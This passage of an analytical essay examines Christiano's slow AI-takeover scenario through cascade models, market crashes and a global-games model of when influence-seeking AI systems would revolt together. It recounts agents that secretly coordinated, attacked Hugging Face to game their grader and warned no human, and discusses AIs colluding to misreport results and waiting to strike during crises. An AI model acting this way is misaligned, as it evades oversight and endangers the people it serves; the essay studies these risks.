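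A single random network with an average of four links per node keeps a connected core until 75% of its nodes are gone. For two interdependent networks of the same kind, the calculated limit is about 39%. The single network's core shrinks smoothly to nothing, while the pair's core still contains about 31% of the nodes just before the limit and disappears just after it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, also describes continuous decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

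Delegation tends to create these loops. The food-routing system uses police data, the police rely on automated scheduling, the scheduling needs electricity, and the grid needs computers. Each link may save money and work perfectly for years. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up with the same title as the original paper, also covers networks in which only some of the nodes depend on the other network. If few enough do, the collapse is gradual again, so a city gains a lot by keeping even some of its systems able to run alone.

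Interdependence also reverses one of Watts's reassuring results. Buldyrev and colleagues found that networks with a few highly connected nodes cope well with random failures when they stand alone, but do worse when they depend on each other. A highly connected node in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

In the mathematical model, a collapse that begins just past the limit goes through many small rounds before it finishes, and the closer it starts to the limit, the more rounds there are. This gives engineers longer to step in, but in its middle rounds a slow collapse also looks a lot like a problem that is settling down.

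All three models leave out the engineers who would respond to a failure. In the simple version of Granovetter's model, rioters never go home, and in Watts's network, a failed node stays failed. Real cascades show what happens when people can respond, and two well-studied ones occurred in financial markets.

### August 2007: selling that caused more selling

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares by computer model suffered some of the worst losses in their history. They held large numbers of shares and bet against others so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on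 Thursday, although the wider stock market barely moved on the first two of those days. The press reported that some well-known funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. The selling moved prices against every fund that held similar shares. Those funds reached their loss limits and sold too, which moved prices further. No program had to malfunction, and cutting risk after a heavy loss was sensible for each fund individually.

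The conditions for this had built up over twelve years. As competition increased, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep their profits up. By Khandani and Lo's formula, a fund with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of its own would have lost about 27% in those three days, compared with 6.85% at the ordinary limit of two to one. As funds borrowed more, it took less selling by others to force a fund to sell. The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress during the financial crisis of August 1998.

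The cascade stopped when the forced selling ran out. The strategy regained 5.92% on Friday and finished the week down only 0.43%, so weekly figures alone would not have revealed the losses during it. Funds that had sold on the way down missed part of the recovery. Using transaction records, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced the main wave of selling to Monday, from the market's opening until about one o'clock. The worst losses came over the following three days, as market-makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew their money. By then the original trigger was probably over, so it was too late to prevent those losses by stopping it.

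### May 2010: a five-second pause

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much quicker. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, US regulators concluded that it began when a trader set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Volume is usually a reasonable proxy for how much selling a market can absorb, but that afternoon it stopped being one. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised volume even though few of them wanted to keep what they bought, and the algorithm responded by selling faster.

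FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. Investors selling for longer-term reasons, including the one using this algorithm, sold a net 80,000 or so, while those buying for such reasons took only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices then steadied and began to recover. The pause worked even though no one had found the cause and the algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

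Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' explanation, which is that a pause gives traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. But pausing made matters worse in a second crisis, which hit individual shares at about the same time. Many automated traders had each stopped independently when prices looked wrong, which left almost nobody to buy, and a few shares in large companies briefly sold for a penny. A pause can therefore end a cascade if it covers everybody, but can feed one if each participant pauses separately. This is a problem for the city, where every system may have a sensible rule to shut down when its data look strange, because each shutdown gives the next system strange data.

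The exchange's owner disputed the regulators' account. In a response reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and that the market had already been deteriorating. CME Group (2010) had said a few days after the crash that its markets functioned properly and that it had found no erroneous trades. If the exchange is right, the premise that a local failure can spread looks somewhat stronger, because a cascade that needs neither a faulty order nor a very large seller is harder to prevent by inspecting each part of the system.

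### Faster traders

AI could make market cascades both faster and rarer. When a shock hits, a trading system can sell before the others do, or hold on and buy while prices are low. If it judges the shock to be minor, buying is profitable and steadies the market, and a system that judges well will do this on most days. If it judges the shock to be serious, it has reason to sell at once, because the first seller gets the best price. Other fast systems can reach the same conclusion, so they may all sell within moments. The result would be long periods of unusual calm interrupted by occasional violent falls, much like Watts's networks near their upper edge.

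Systems that learn from each other's trades could also learn to expect each other's selling and so cause a crash that none of them planned. This is still an argument about incentives, because the episodes of 2007 and 2010 involved fixed rules that people wrote. An AI trader that could recognise the early stage of a cascade might instead buy into it and end it.

Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) compares an assessment by economists on the policy site VoxEU with a *Time* article about AI emergencies. It objects that *Time* treats panic as the real danger and neglects breakdowns that people can't easily fix, or perhaps can't fix at all. The threshold model can include both, since a breakdown that stays unrepaired keeps pushing frightened people past their thresholds. The *Time* article usefully points out that an AI emergency would probably look at first like a generic outage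 or a security failure, and that people might learn only later, or never, that AI was involved. The futures exchange didn't need to know the cause because it could pause activity from one place, which a city can't do.

Most evidence of cascades among AI agents comes from experiments such as Vaid's, in which cheating spread among agents that were all working on programming problems. The kind of cascade Christiano describes would have to spread across different sectors, from policing to food to hospitals.

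### What it takes to stop one

Suppose each failing system causes 1.5 others to fail on average. Starting from one failure, the tenth round adds about 58 more. If people or automatic safeguards can isolate half of the failing systems before they do any harm, the average falls to 0.75, and the expected total, including the first, is only four. The safeguards can end the cascade while missing half of the failures, and without identifying the original cause, as long as they keep the average below one.

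Markets have adopted this approach. On 10 June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, approved a trial rule that would pause trading nationwide for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole stock market after a very large fall. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) covers March 2020, when those rules halted all US share trading four times. Trading resumed each time, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

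These pauses do little harm because people can go without share trading for fifteen minutes, but a city can't pause its hospitals or its power supply. It can isolate a failing system there only if something else, usually a group of people with a written plan, can do the work in the meantime. So a city needs the same fallbacks to stop a cascade as to recover from one, and it becomes less able to do either as the dispatchers retire. Most cascades would end early in a society that had kept its fallbacks, so the spread premise would usually be false there. Without them, a shock could travel much further, and faster than people could organise a response by hand.

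### What a chain of malfunctions leaves out

The threshold model also suggests why a collapse might last longer than its cause. In the city in the third row of the table, three systems fail on an ordinary day. If a bad storm takes out 20, the rest fail too. When the weather clears, an engineer restarts the hospital's staffing system, but it fails again because the other 99 systems are down. Restarts begin to hold only when fewer than about eight systems are failing, so the engineers have to bring back more than 90 at nearly the same time. If the food runs out before they manage it, many people could die, even though none of the systems had goals of its own.

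Even then, people would have options that the model leaves out. They could draw up rosters by hand for the most urgent services, bring in power and trucks from cities that the storm missed, and rebuild with fewer links. Nothing would be working against them. After the flash crash, the CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within twelve days, and the new trading pauses were approved within five weeks. In Christiano's catastrophe, people have no such opportunity to correct course.

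If people gave a system emergency powers during the recovery, as the mayor did with the patrol planner, they could withdraw them later unless the system resisted. A lasting loss of control therefore also requires systems that were seeking influence before the shock. The malfunction would give those systems an opportunity, and whether people lost control permanently would depend on how many of them took it.

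## Whether influence-seeking systems would turn together

A malfunctioning system fails whatever the others do, but an influence-seeking system has to consider whether the others will act too. If the patrol planner turns on the city alone, the mayor will switch it off by the evening. If the planner, the payroll system and the controllers of the power grid all turn in the same week, she may have no way to stop them. To join in, each system therefore has to give up a safe and growing position without being sure that the others will do the same.

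### Ngo's world leaders and Dai's warlords

In the comments under Christiano's essay, Richard Ngo argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so he expected them to police one another and strengthen the safeguards against one. He compared the systems turning together to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment. The world may already be unable to recover from such coups, but that doesn't make them likely, because leaders have no strong way to coordinate or to make promises that would still bind them afterwards.

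Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, thought that influence-seeking systems might gain more from a catastrophe than from following the existing rules, because they could seize resources that people own. They might also expect people to organise eventually and take back the influence they had lost, in which case a system that kept the peace would lose out anyway. Dai doubted that the systems would need firm agreements to turn together, and his example was China's Warlord Era, which he called a correlated "military commander failure". He suggested that the leaders of rich democracies don't stage coups because they can't see what a coup would let them do that they can't do already.

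The Warlord Era began after Yuan Shikai, the general who had become China's president, died in 1916. No successor could command the whole army, so regional commanders kept the troops and taxes of their own provinces and fought over the capital. They needed no general pact, because each was responding to the weakness of the central government, and each one's actions weakened it further. This is decent evidence that many armed subordinates can stop obeying in the same period without a plan. But a commander with loyal troops could hold his province for a while even if most of the others stayed obedient, while an AI system that plans patrols can't hold any territory once its electricity is cut off. The loss of control also wasn't permanent, since the Nationalist government reunited most of the country, at least in name, in 1928.

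Ngo replied that the key issue was whether a group of systems able to cause a catastrophe, and to benefit from it, could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company does now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. One reason might be that a few country-sized systems could agree among themselves, while company-sized ones would need hundreds of allies, any of which could report the plan.

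Dai asked whether the systems would eventually get there anyway if nobody solved alignment. Ngo said they probably would, but he was quite uncertain. He thought it would depend on whether attack or defence had the advantage, how many powerful systems were mostly aligned, whether the influence-seekers were willing to gamble, and how they governed themselves. He was mostly questioning whether things would go badly in this particular way. Dai suggested an alternative in which systems that expected to end up with nearly everything would have no reason to disrupt things, and people would lose almost as much without any collapse.

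### A game that can end in two ways

In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that each system would join a takeover only if it expected the others to, as in a human revolt. Economists can work out when such revolts should happen using "global games", a method Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later used it to explain currency attacks, in which a speculator profits from selling only if enough others sell too.

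Suppose, with invented numbers, that many influence-seeking systems of equal size run the city. A system that keeps cooperating gets a payoff of 1. A system that defects gets 3 if at least a share *k* of all the systems defect, and 0 otherwise. The better people could cope with a defection, the higher *k* is. It might be 90% while people can still run the city's police, food deliveries and power themselves, and it falls as the dispatchers retire.

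If every system knows that *k* is exactly 80%, the game can end in two ways. When they all expect the others to cooperate, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields 1, so nobody defects. When they all expect the others to defect, defecting yields 3 and cooperating still yields 1, so everybody defects. The payoffs don't determine which outcome occurs, which is why Ngo and Dai could each describe a coherent scenario.

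Carlsson and van Damme's insight was that a little uncertainty can settle the matter. Let each system estimate *k* with a small error, without seeing the others' estimates. Systems with low estimates will defect and systems with high estimates will cooperate, so there is a borderline somewhere between them. A system on the borderline doesn't know whether its own error was upwards or downwards. Its estimate could be among the lowest or among the highest, and so any share of the others, from none to all of them, is equally likely to be defecting. The chance that this share reaches *k* is 1 − *k*. Defecting is therefore worth 3(1 − *k*) on average, and it beats cooperating when

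3(1 − *k*) > 1, or *k* < 2/3.

At 80% defecting is worth only 0.6, and at 60% it is worth 1.2.

Systems may defect even when they could all stay comfortably at peace. A system whose estimate of *k* is close to zero thinks it could succeed alone, so it defects whatever it expects the others to do. A system with a slightly higher estimate knows that the others' estimates are close to its own and that many may be low enough to make them defect for certain, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to the next estimate up, and so on. At the other end, a system that puts *k* above 100% expects even a unanimous defection to fail, so it cooperates, and a system with a slightly lower estimate does the same. The two chains of reasoning meet at two-thirds, so systems with estimates below that defect and those with estimates above it cooperate.

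If *k* starts at 90% and falls by three percentage points a year, and estimates are never off by more than one point, every system still cooperates in year 7, when *k* is 69%, but every system defects in year 8, when it is 66%. The mayor sees eight years of steady automation and perfect obedience, and then every system revolts at once. No system has changed its goals, become more capable, or sent a message to another.

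The same calculation can include Ngo's objection. If the systems have more to lose, the payoff from cooperating might be 2. They then defect only when 3(1 − *k*) exceeds 2, or when *k* is below a third, which delays the revolt until year 19. Policing would delay it further by raising *k*, since defectors would also have to overcome the police. Dai's suggestion that people will try to take influence back has the opposite effect. If each system expects to lose half of what it now has, the payoff from cooperating is only 0.5, and the systems defect as soon as *k* drops below five-sixths.

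Suppose a failed defector loses 3 instead of getting 0, perhaps because its developer deletes it and everything it has built. If the reward for cooperating is 1 again, the systems switch when *k* falls below a third, just as they did when the reward was 2. So in this game, a credible threat against failed revolts gives the city the same eleven-year delay as doubling the systems' rewards for cooperating. Both measures only delay the switch, because *k* keeps falling.

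The sudden switch rests on many assumptions. The systems are equal in size and want the same kind of thing. They decide once, at the same time, without communicating or watching one another. They have little information about *k* beyond their own estimates, and they think it possible that one system could win alone or that all of them together would lose. Success is all or nothing. Every system also reasons this well and believes that the others do. Real systems would probably break several of these assumptions, some in ways that make a joint defection more likely and others in ways that make it less likely.

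### A crisis as a signal

Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. Sammy Martin, in a 2021 analysis of takeover stories that he wrote with Sam Clarke's help, read this as an answer to the coordination problem. In his reading, a crisis lowers the ability that a takeover requires and gives influence-seeking systems a Schelling point, an option that each chooses without communicating because it expects the others to choose it. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange a place, many chose Grand Central Station.

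If a month-long blackout cuts *k* from 80% to 60% within days, the city crosses the two-thirds line without the slow approach, and each system defects on its own private estimate. The signalling effect can occur even if *k* stays the same, because the blackout is public. Every system sees it and knows that the others see it too, so they no longer have to treat every share of defectors as equally likely. Morris and Shin found that sufficiently precise public information can restore two possible outcomes, with each player's behaviour depending on what it expects the others to do.

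If the payoff from cooperating is 1, a system defects when it thinks the probability that enough others will join is above one third. The threshold rises to two thirds if the payoff is 2. A signal that made every system 90% confident that enough others would join would therefore set off a revolt, even if the systems had as much to lose as Ngo supposed, and even at a value of *k* where their private estimates would have kept them all cooperating.

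But a public event can just as easily lead the systems to stay put. If each one expects the others to be cautious during the blackout, none acts, even at a *k* of 40%. Schelling's strangers chose the station because it was famous in the culture they shared. AI systems would need a similar reason to see a blackout as the moment to act. They might have one, since many of them train on the same public internet, which now includes a good deal of writing about why a crisis would be that moment. Nobody has tested whether models from different companies would choose the same occasion.

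The mayor could also use public signals. If the city held a public weekend drill and successfully ran its deliveries by hand, every system would raise its estimate of *k*, and each would know that the others had seen the drill too.

### What each system stands to win

The payoffs of 1 and 3 leave out most of what the systems would have to weigh. Joe Carlsmith, who had argued with Aschenbrenner about whether AI systems would all go wrong together, published a framework in 2024 for when an AI would rationally try to take over the world. Under this framework, the AI must be able to plan, act on its plans and carry them through, and a takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful, so a system with five minutes to fetch someone's coffee would gain nothing from one.

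According to Carlsmith, whether a system that meets these conditions would attempt a takeover depends on how content it would be without one, how much it wants the world a successful one would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. In the game, the payoff of 1 represents contentment without a takeover, the 3 represents the value of success minus any dislike of the means, and the 0 represents failure.

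Carlsmith notes that the classic arguments for AI risk seldom cover these quantities, because they assume an AI so capable that it could take over easily and by many routes. In that case even a faint preference for a takeover is enough, and the AI can find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. He recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has produced the one paperclip its owner wanted. If the attempt carried even a 1% chance that the AI would be shut down and the paperclip destroyed, the plan would look much less appealing. A system that depends on the cooperation of others faces a much higher risk of failure than 1%.

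Systems with different goals would also have to divide whatever they won, so each could expect less from a joint takeover. Carlsmith stresses that a system has to value the kind of takeover that is actually available. It might want to control a flourishing society but not one it had to devastate in the process.

The events that make defection easier also damage what the defectors would inherit, which weakens the case for striking during a crisis. In the game, a blackout that cuts *k* from 80% to 60% sets off a revolt if success is still worth 3. If the destruction halves the prize to 1.5, the systems defect only when *k* is below a third, so they don't revolt at 60%. Dai's warlords accepted a damaged prize, but they had few better options.

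Carlsmith doesn't find coalitions reassuring overall. He is more optimistic about preventing one system from gaining a decisive advantage than about preventing a group of systems with different values from gaining one together. He also thinks coalitions have received much less attention than a single all-powerful AI.

One commenter on the framework thought it left out the strongest reason for calm, which is that an AI could become rich and powerful lawfully. It could sell its services, save, and buy a huge number of paperclips without fighting anyone. War is wasteful and might fail, and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist an attempt to conquer the world. If a war came anyway, the commenter expected coalitions of people and AIs on both sides. Another reader answered that most of these considerations also applied between modern humans and Neanderthals, who fought among themselves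 and had reasons to avoid costly violence, and the Neanderthals still died out. The comparison is a fair warning that peaceful competition can end with one side dying out, but it gives little support to the idea of a sudden collapse, since the Neanderthals did not vanish in a single joint attack.

People could raise an AI's payoff from cooperating with them by offering an amnesty, an idea Daniel Kokotajlo discussed in 2023 while he was at OpenAI. Any AI that admitted to being misaligned would get much of what it wanted, such as its own data centre or a large pile of paperclips. The offer could never tempt an AI that was certain to win, but it might tempt one that needed help to win. Kokotajlo's main worry was that people would break the deal, and an AI that expected them to would keep quiet.

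He also expected the natural factions to be all the copies of one company's model, perhaps three to ten factions, each with shared values. That would make the game easier to win. At a *k* of 60%, a small system that treats every possible share of defectors among the others as equally likely values defection at 1.2. A faction with 40% of the systems, acting together, needs only a third of the rest to join it, so on the same assumption it values defection at 2. Such a faction would act like one of Ngo's country-sized systems, even though no single system had grown.

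### Systems that move too early

A reviewer of Christiano's essay who writes as niplav doubted that such varied systems could hold back until the right moment. Some would gain by moving first, and each early attempt would make people more likely to do something about the rest.

Something similar happens in the global game. If estimates of *k* are off by at most one point, no system defects early. If they can be off by up to ten points in either direction, the systems that most underestimate *k* start to defect years before enough others are ready. The table uses the same falling *k* as before, with cooperation worth 1.

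| Year | Share needed (*k*) | Share defecting, errors up to 1 point | Share defecting, errors up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 78% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 6 | 72% | 0% | 40% |
| 7 | 69% | 0% | 55% |
| 8 | 66% | 100% | 70% |

The revolt succeeds in year 8 either way, but in the last column four failed revolts come before it, each larger than the last. So the sudden ending needs systems that judge people's weakness accurately and similarly. The table treats each year as a separate game, so nobody learns from earlier revolts and people do nothing between them. In reality, people would remove the systems that had defected, which would help but would also leave behind the systems with more cautious estimates.

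In a 2022 essay, the blogger titotal gave another reason to expect early attempts. If every AI wants the whole world for its own goal, each new AI is a rival, and waiting allows more rivals to appear. In titotal's simple model, a system's chance of final success is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of rivals. If the chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles each year while the number of rivals grows by half, a system does best to wait until its chance of victory stops rising. If the two growth rates are swapped, its chance of final success falls from the start, so its best plan is to attack at once with a 1% chance of defeating humanity.

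A system awaiting replacement is in the same position, since the next version may have different goals. titotal therefore expected a slow takeover to come with "a fireworks display of warning shots", and thought that the other AIs might help people stop whichever one came close to winning. The argument is strongest for systems that want everything, because those that would settle for a share have less to fear from rivals and more reason to wait with them.

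### Do better agents make worse servants?

Robin Hanson thought that economic research on people who hire others to act for them counted against Christiano. Here, the person who hires is the principal and the person who acts is the agent. When principals can't see everything that agents know and do, agents can keep something extra for themselves, called agency rents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) argued that these rents should grow roughly in proportion to the work. If agents produce twice as much, they keep about twice as much, and the principal is still better off.

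As Hanson read it, Christiano's story requires the losses from delegation to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up ruined. He knew of no support for this in the many thousands of papers on agency. Most models in those papers already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are usually modest. He doubted, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing cleverer advisers.

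Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, looked for real cases of child monarchs who were deposed. Richard III was the protector of the young Edward V of England before he took his throne, and the boy was probably killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that Hanson had drawn on economics, where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal, and had left out politics, where they often can't. One reader objected that these cases prove little, because if advisers deposed adult rulers just as often, a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser may not be what matters.

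Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson defended Christiano differently in 2020. They asked him whether his story implied extremely high agency rents. He said it didn't, because AI systems could keep an ordinary share for years and do harm later with the influence they had saved up. Agency models don't cover that later harm. If an employee buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, the loss doesn't show up as an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found only two. They were less convinced by Armstrong, because they thought people who couldn't enforce their bargains with AI would soon stop using it.

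Their reply fits the game well. In year 7, every system in the city is doing its job, and the city's losses to its agents could be as small a share of output as in year 1, right up to the revolt. But Hanson's challenge still has some force against the claim that AI systems would be unusually bad agents to begin with. His own list of what makes agents harder to manage, though, includes how easily they can coordinate, and AI systems may differ a good deal from royal advisers in that respect.

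### What the agents did in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how readily AI agents act together. OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

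Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so they shared an interest in fooling the program they believed would grade them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

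The spread of participation resembled Granovetter's threshold model. Among agents already active in the group, participation stayed at about 20% until one agent showed that a way in worked, then rose above 90% within hours. Unlike the systems in the global game, these agents could watch each other succeed before committing.

The agents also organised themselves. One handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the group developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The organisers sought out agents with little of their working budget left for this role, as Ngo's reasoning would suggest, since those agents had the least to lose. Another agent called off a risky experiment because the danger to its own score outweighed the likely benefit to the group.

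The coordination was far from perfect. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a high-stakes step and then went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. Activity fell sharply after many agents, including the most important organisers, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why they stopped.

This incident counts against Ngo's expectation that powerful systems would police each other. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. But according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous website that summarises the evidence, METR found no sign that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn a human, though three considered it. Other models might behave better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported every faulty test in Vaid's experiments.

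The incident shows that agents can quickly form a large group without prior arrangement and against their instructions. It shows much less about whether rival systems would defect together, because the agents were mostly copies with a common aim, and a trick that fooled the grader would have helped all of them without leaving less for anyone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to a single internal OpenAI model and only about 5% to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

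Influence-seeking systems from competing companies would have to trust partners that wanted the same influence for themselves, and to wait, perhaps for years, while any of them could expose the others. The agents in July, by contrast, had a few days to pass a test, and they started the attack as soon as they saw that it could work.

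## Whether smaller failures would give warning

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gave themselves away. If AI systems usually do that, people will learn about the danger while they can still cut back their dependence on AI, and a slow loss of control need not end in a sudden one. Christiano's argument therefore relies on the no-warning premise to explain why people would pass the point of no recovery before anything had alarmed them enough to stop.

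Christiano thought people might do little about a danger of unknown size until they got a clear warning, because reducing the danger might be expensive. A society that is good at stopping small failures might never get that warning.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Suppose that 100 failures begin in the city every year, and that the share with a force above *x* is 1/*x*², where force measures how hard a failure is to stop. Then 25 failures a year exceed 2, one exceeds 10, and a failure above 100, from which the city could not recover, comes about once a century. The city's engineers can stop failures up to a certain force before they do harm, but not stronger ones.

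| Engineers can stop a force up to | Medium failures that get out | Chance that the first failure to get out is the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about one a year | 1% |
| 30 | one in 10 years | 9% |
| 50 | one in 33 years | 25% |
| 90 | one in about 430 years | 81% |

The risk of disaster is the same in every row. In the first row, residents can expect about 99 medium failures before the disaster. In the last row, the disaster will probably be the first failure that anyone outside the control room notices.

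The mayor learns little from a long period without a disaster. Suppose she thinks the average rate is equally likely to be one disaster per century or one per ten thousand years. After twenty years without a disaster, she should still give the higher rate a probability of 45%.

The engineers have done nothing wrong, since stopping medium failures is a benefit and doesn't add to the yearly risk. The harm comes if quiet years persuade the city to close more dispatch offices. If the city then can't recover from a force of 50, when before it could recover from anything below 100, the disaster comes once in 25 years instead of once in 100.

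Unlike the residents, the engineers see all 100 failures, including the ones they stop. If they record how hard each was to stop, they can estimate how often a failure above 100 will occur, even if they have never seen one. Near misses can therefore replace medium failures as a warning, provided that engineers record and share them and that the pattern holds for larger failures.

Smaller failures might give warning of larger malfunctions, but an AI system that plans to gain influence behaves well until it expects to succeed. The failures of other systems are therefore a poor guide to when it will stop behaving well.

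### How long the fixes keep working

In their 2021 analysis of takeover stories, Sammy Martin and Sam Clarke use "hackability" to mean the extent to which short-term fixes are enough to keep AI systems doing what people want. A fix might be closer oversight, more sensors or an adjusted reward. It works only if people notice the problem early and find a correction that lasts.

If such fixes always work, people can keep correcting their systems until they are safe, and there is no disaster. If they never work, the patrol planner keeps misbehaving after each patch, and people may be alarmed enough to halt deployment until they have a real solution. Martin and Clarke think the most dangerous case is in between, where fixes work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones. People grow more confident with each successful patch, so they deploy more systems and hand them more decisions before the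 patches stop working.

The longer fixes work, the less warning the city gets. Suppose the planner's ability rises by one point a year and it could take over at 10. If fixes work until its ability reaches *h*, the city gets 10 − *h* years of alarms, which is nine years if *h* is 1 and two years if *h* is 8. Two years is too short if the city needs three to hire and train new dispatchers. Fixes avoid the disaster only if they never fail. Fixes that last until 12 postpone it by two years but give no alarm, because the planner can already take over when they fail.

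Fixes can also teach systems to hide misbehavior. Martin and Clarke discuss an AI-run factory that colludes with its AI auditors to report excellent results it didn't achieve. Discovering the fraud gives people a useful warning. But if both systems plan far enough ahead, they will realize that people would probably catch them, and will report honestly until they are much stronger, so this warning never comes.

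Martin and Clarke, however, don't think the events in Part II of Christiano's essay would unfold quietly. They expect influence-seeking to be hard to train away, so the early failures could be violent, and they list "an escalating series of disasters" among the warnings that people respond to inadequately. On that reading, the story has to assume instead that people see the warnings and carry on.

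In fast takeover stories, nobody has time to respond, but slow ones need a reason why many companies and governments keep deploying dangerous systems for years. Martin and Clarke attribute this to competitive pressure from profits, shareholders and military rivals.

There is a historical comparison for each side. The United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in every war where they might have gained a temporary advantage, but no country stopped industrialising when the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. Leaders knew that a nuclear war would be catastrophic and that the consequences would follow quickly. With coal and oil, the benefits came first, and much of the damage fell later and on other people. For warnings about AI to work well, the harm would have to come soon after a bad decision and hurt whoever made it, as with nuclear weapons.

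### When the warnings do the damage

Martin and Clarke also describe a story called "Compounding Disasters", in which medium-sized failures do happen and weaken society. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, and people stop trusting their institutions. Autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy them. Society is already weakened when the final takeover comes, so the AI systems need less ability than they would against a healthy one. By then nobody is trying the fixes, though they might have been easy.

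In the city, a failure that uses up half of the 12-day food reserve is a warning, but it also halves the time residents could last in the next failure. Whether the city ends up safer depends on whether it restores its fallbacks faster than failures use them up.

This story doesn't need the premise that there would be no warning, but it does rely on Martin and Clarke's assumptions of very strong competitive pressure and very bad decisions. The people in it also carry on despite repeatedly having excellent reasons to stop. It is less sudden than Christiano's ending, since residents would live through a worsening crisis before they lost control.

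### Flawed systems that strike early

The blogger titotal, who had argued that rivalry would push AI systems into early attacks, later gave the simpler reason that some systems will have poor judgment, so we should expect warnings. A system can excel at mathematics and still be very bad at politics, and the first one to attack will tend to be the one that most overestimates its chances.

In titotal's first simulation, 1,000 hostile systems each guess how many years of preparation they need. The right answer is 10, and the guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Most guesses are roughly right, but the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years. In a second version, developers release better systems over five years, and the preparation a system needs falls from ten years to one. The median first attack then comes after 1.7 years, from a system that attacks 7.6 years too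 early.

The result depends on how many systems are guessing. With 10 systems, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years, and with three, it has a decent chance of coming on time. This matters if AI systems form only a handful of factions, as Kokotajlo expected, because a thousand copies that share one estimate amount to one guess.

The argument also assumes that the guesses are independent. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the ten forecasting agents that ran on one model, the first of 1,000 attacks would come after about 6.3 years on average, compared with about 3.5 for independent guesses. That is still several years early, so shared errors weaken titotal's argument but don't defeat it.

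A different variation does remove the warning. When titotal spread the releases over 50 years and had the preparation time fall from 100 years to one, the early systems were still preparing when much better ones arrived, and the first attack succeeded. When the preparation time started at 70 years instead, the first attack was premature again. Whether there is a warning therefore depends on how fast AI improves compared with how long its early versions are willing to wait.

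To serve as a warning, an early attack also has to change what people do. titotal considers the objection that a laughably bad attempt might convince people there was no threat, and replies that a series of stronger attempts would not. Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. titotal finds it absurd to think that people would survive several attempts at world conquest and carry on as usual.

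### The warnings before July 2026

No AI has tried to take over the world, but there have been smaller warnings. The August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several from the preceding nine months that should have caused more concern than they did.

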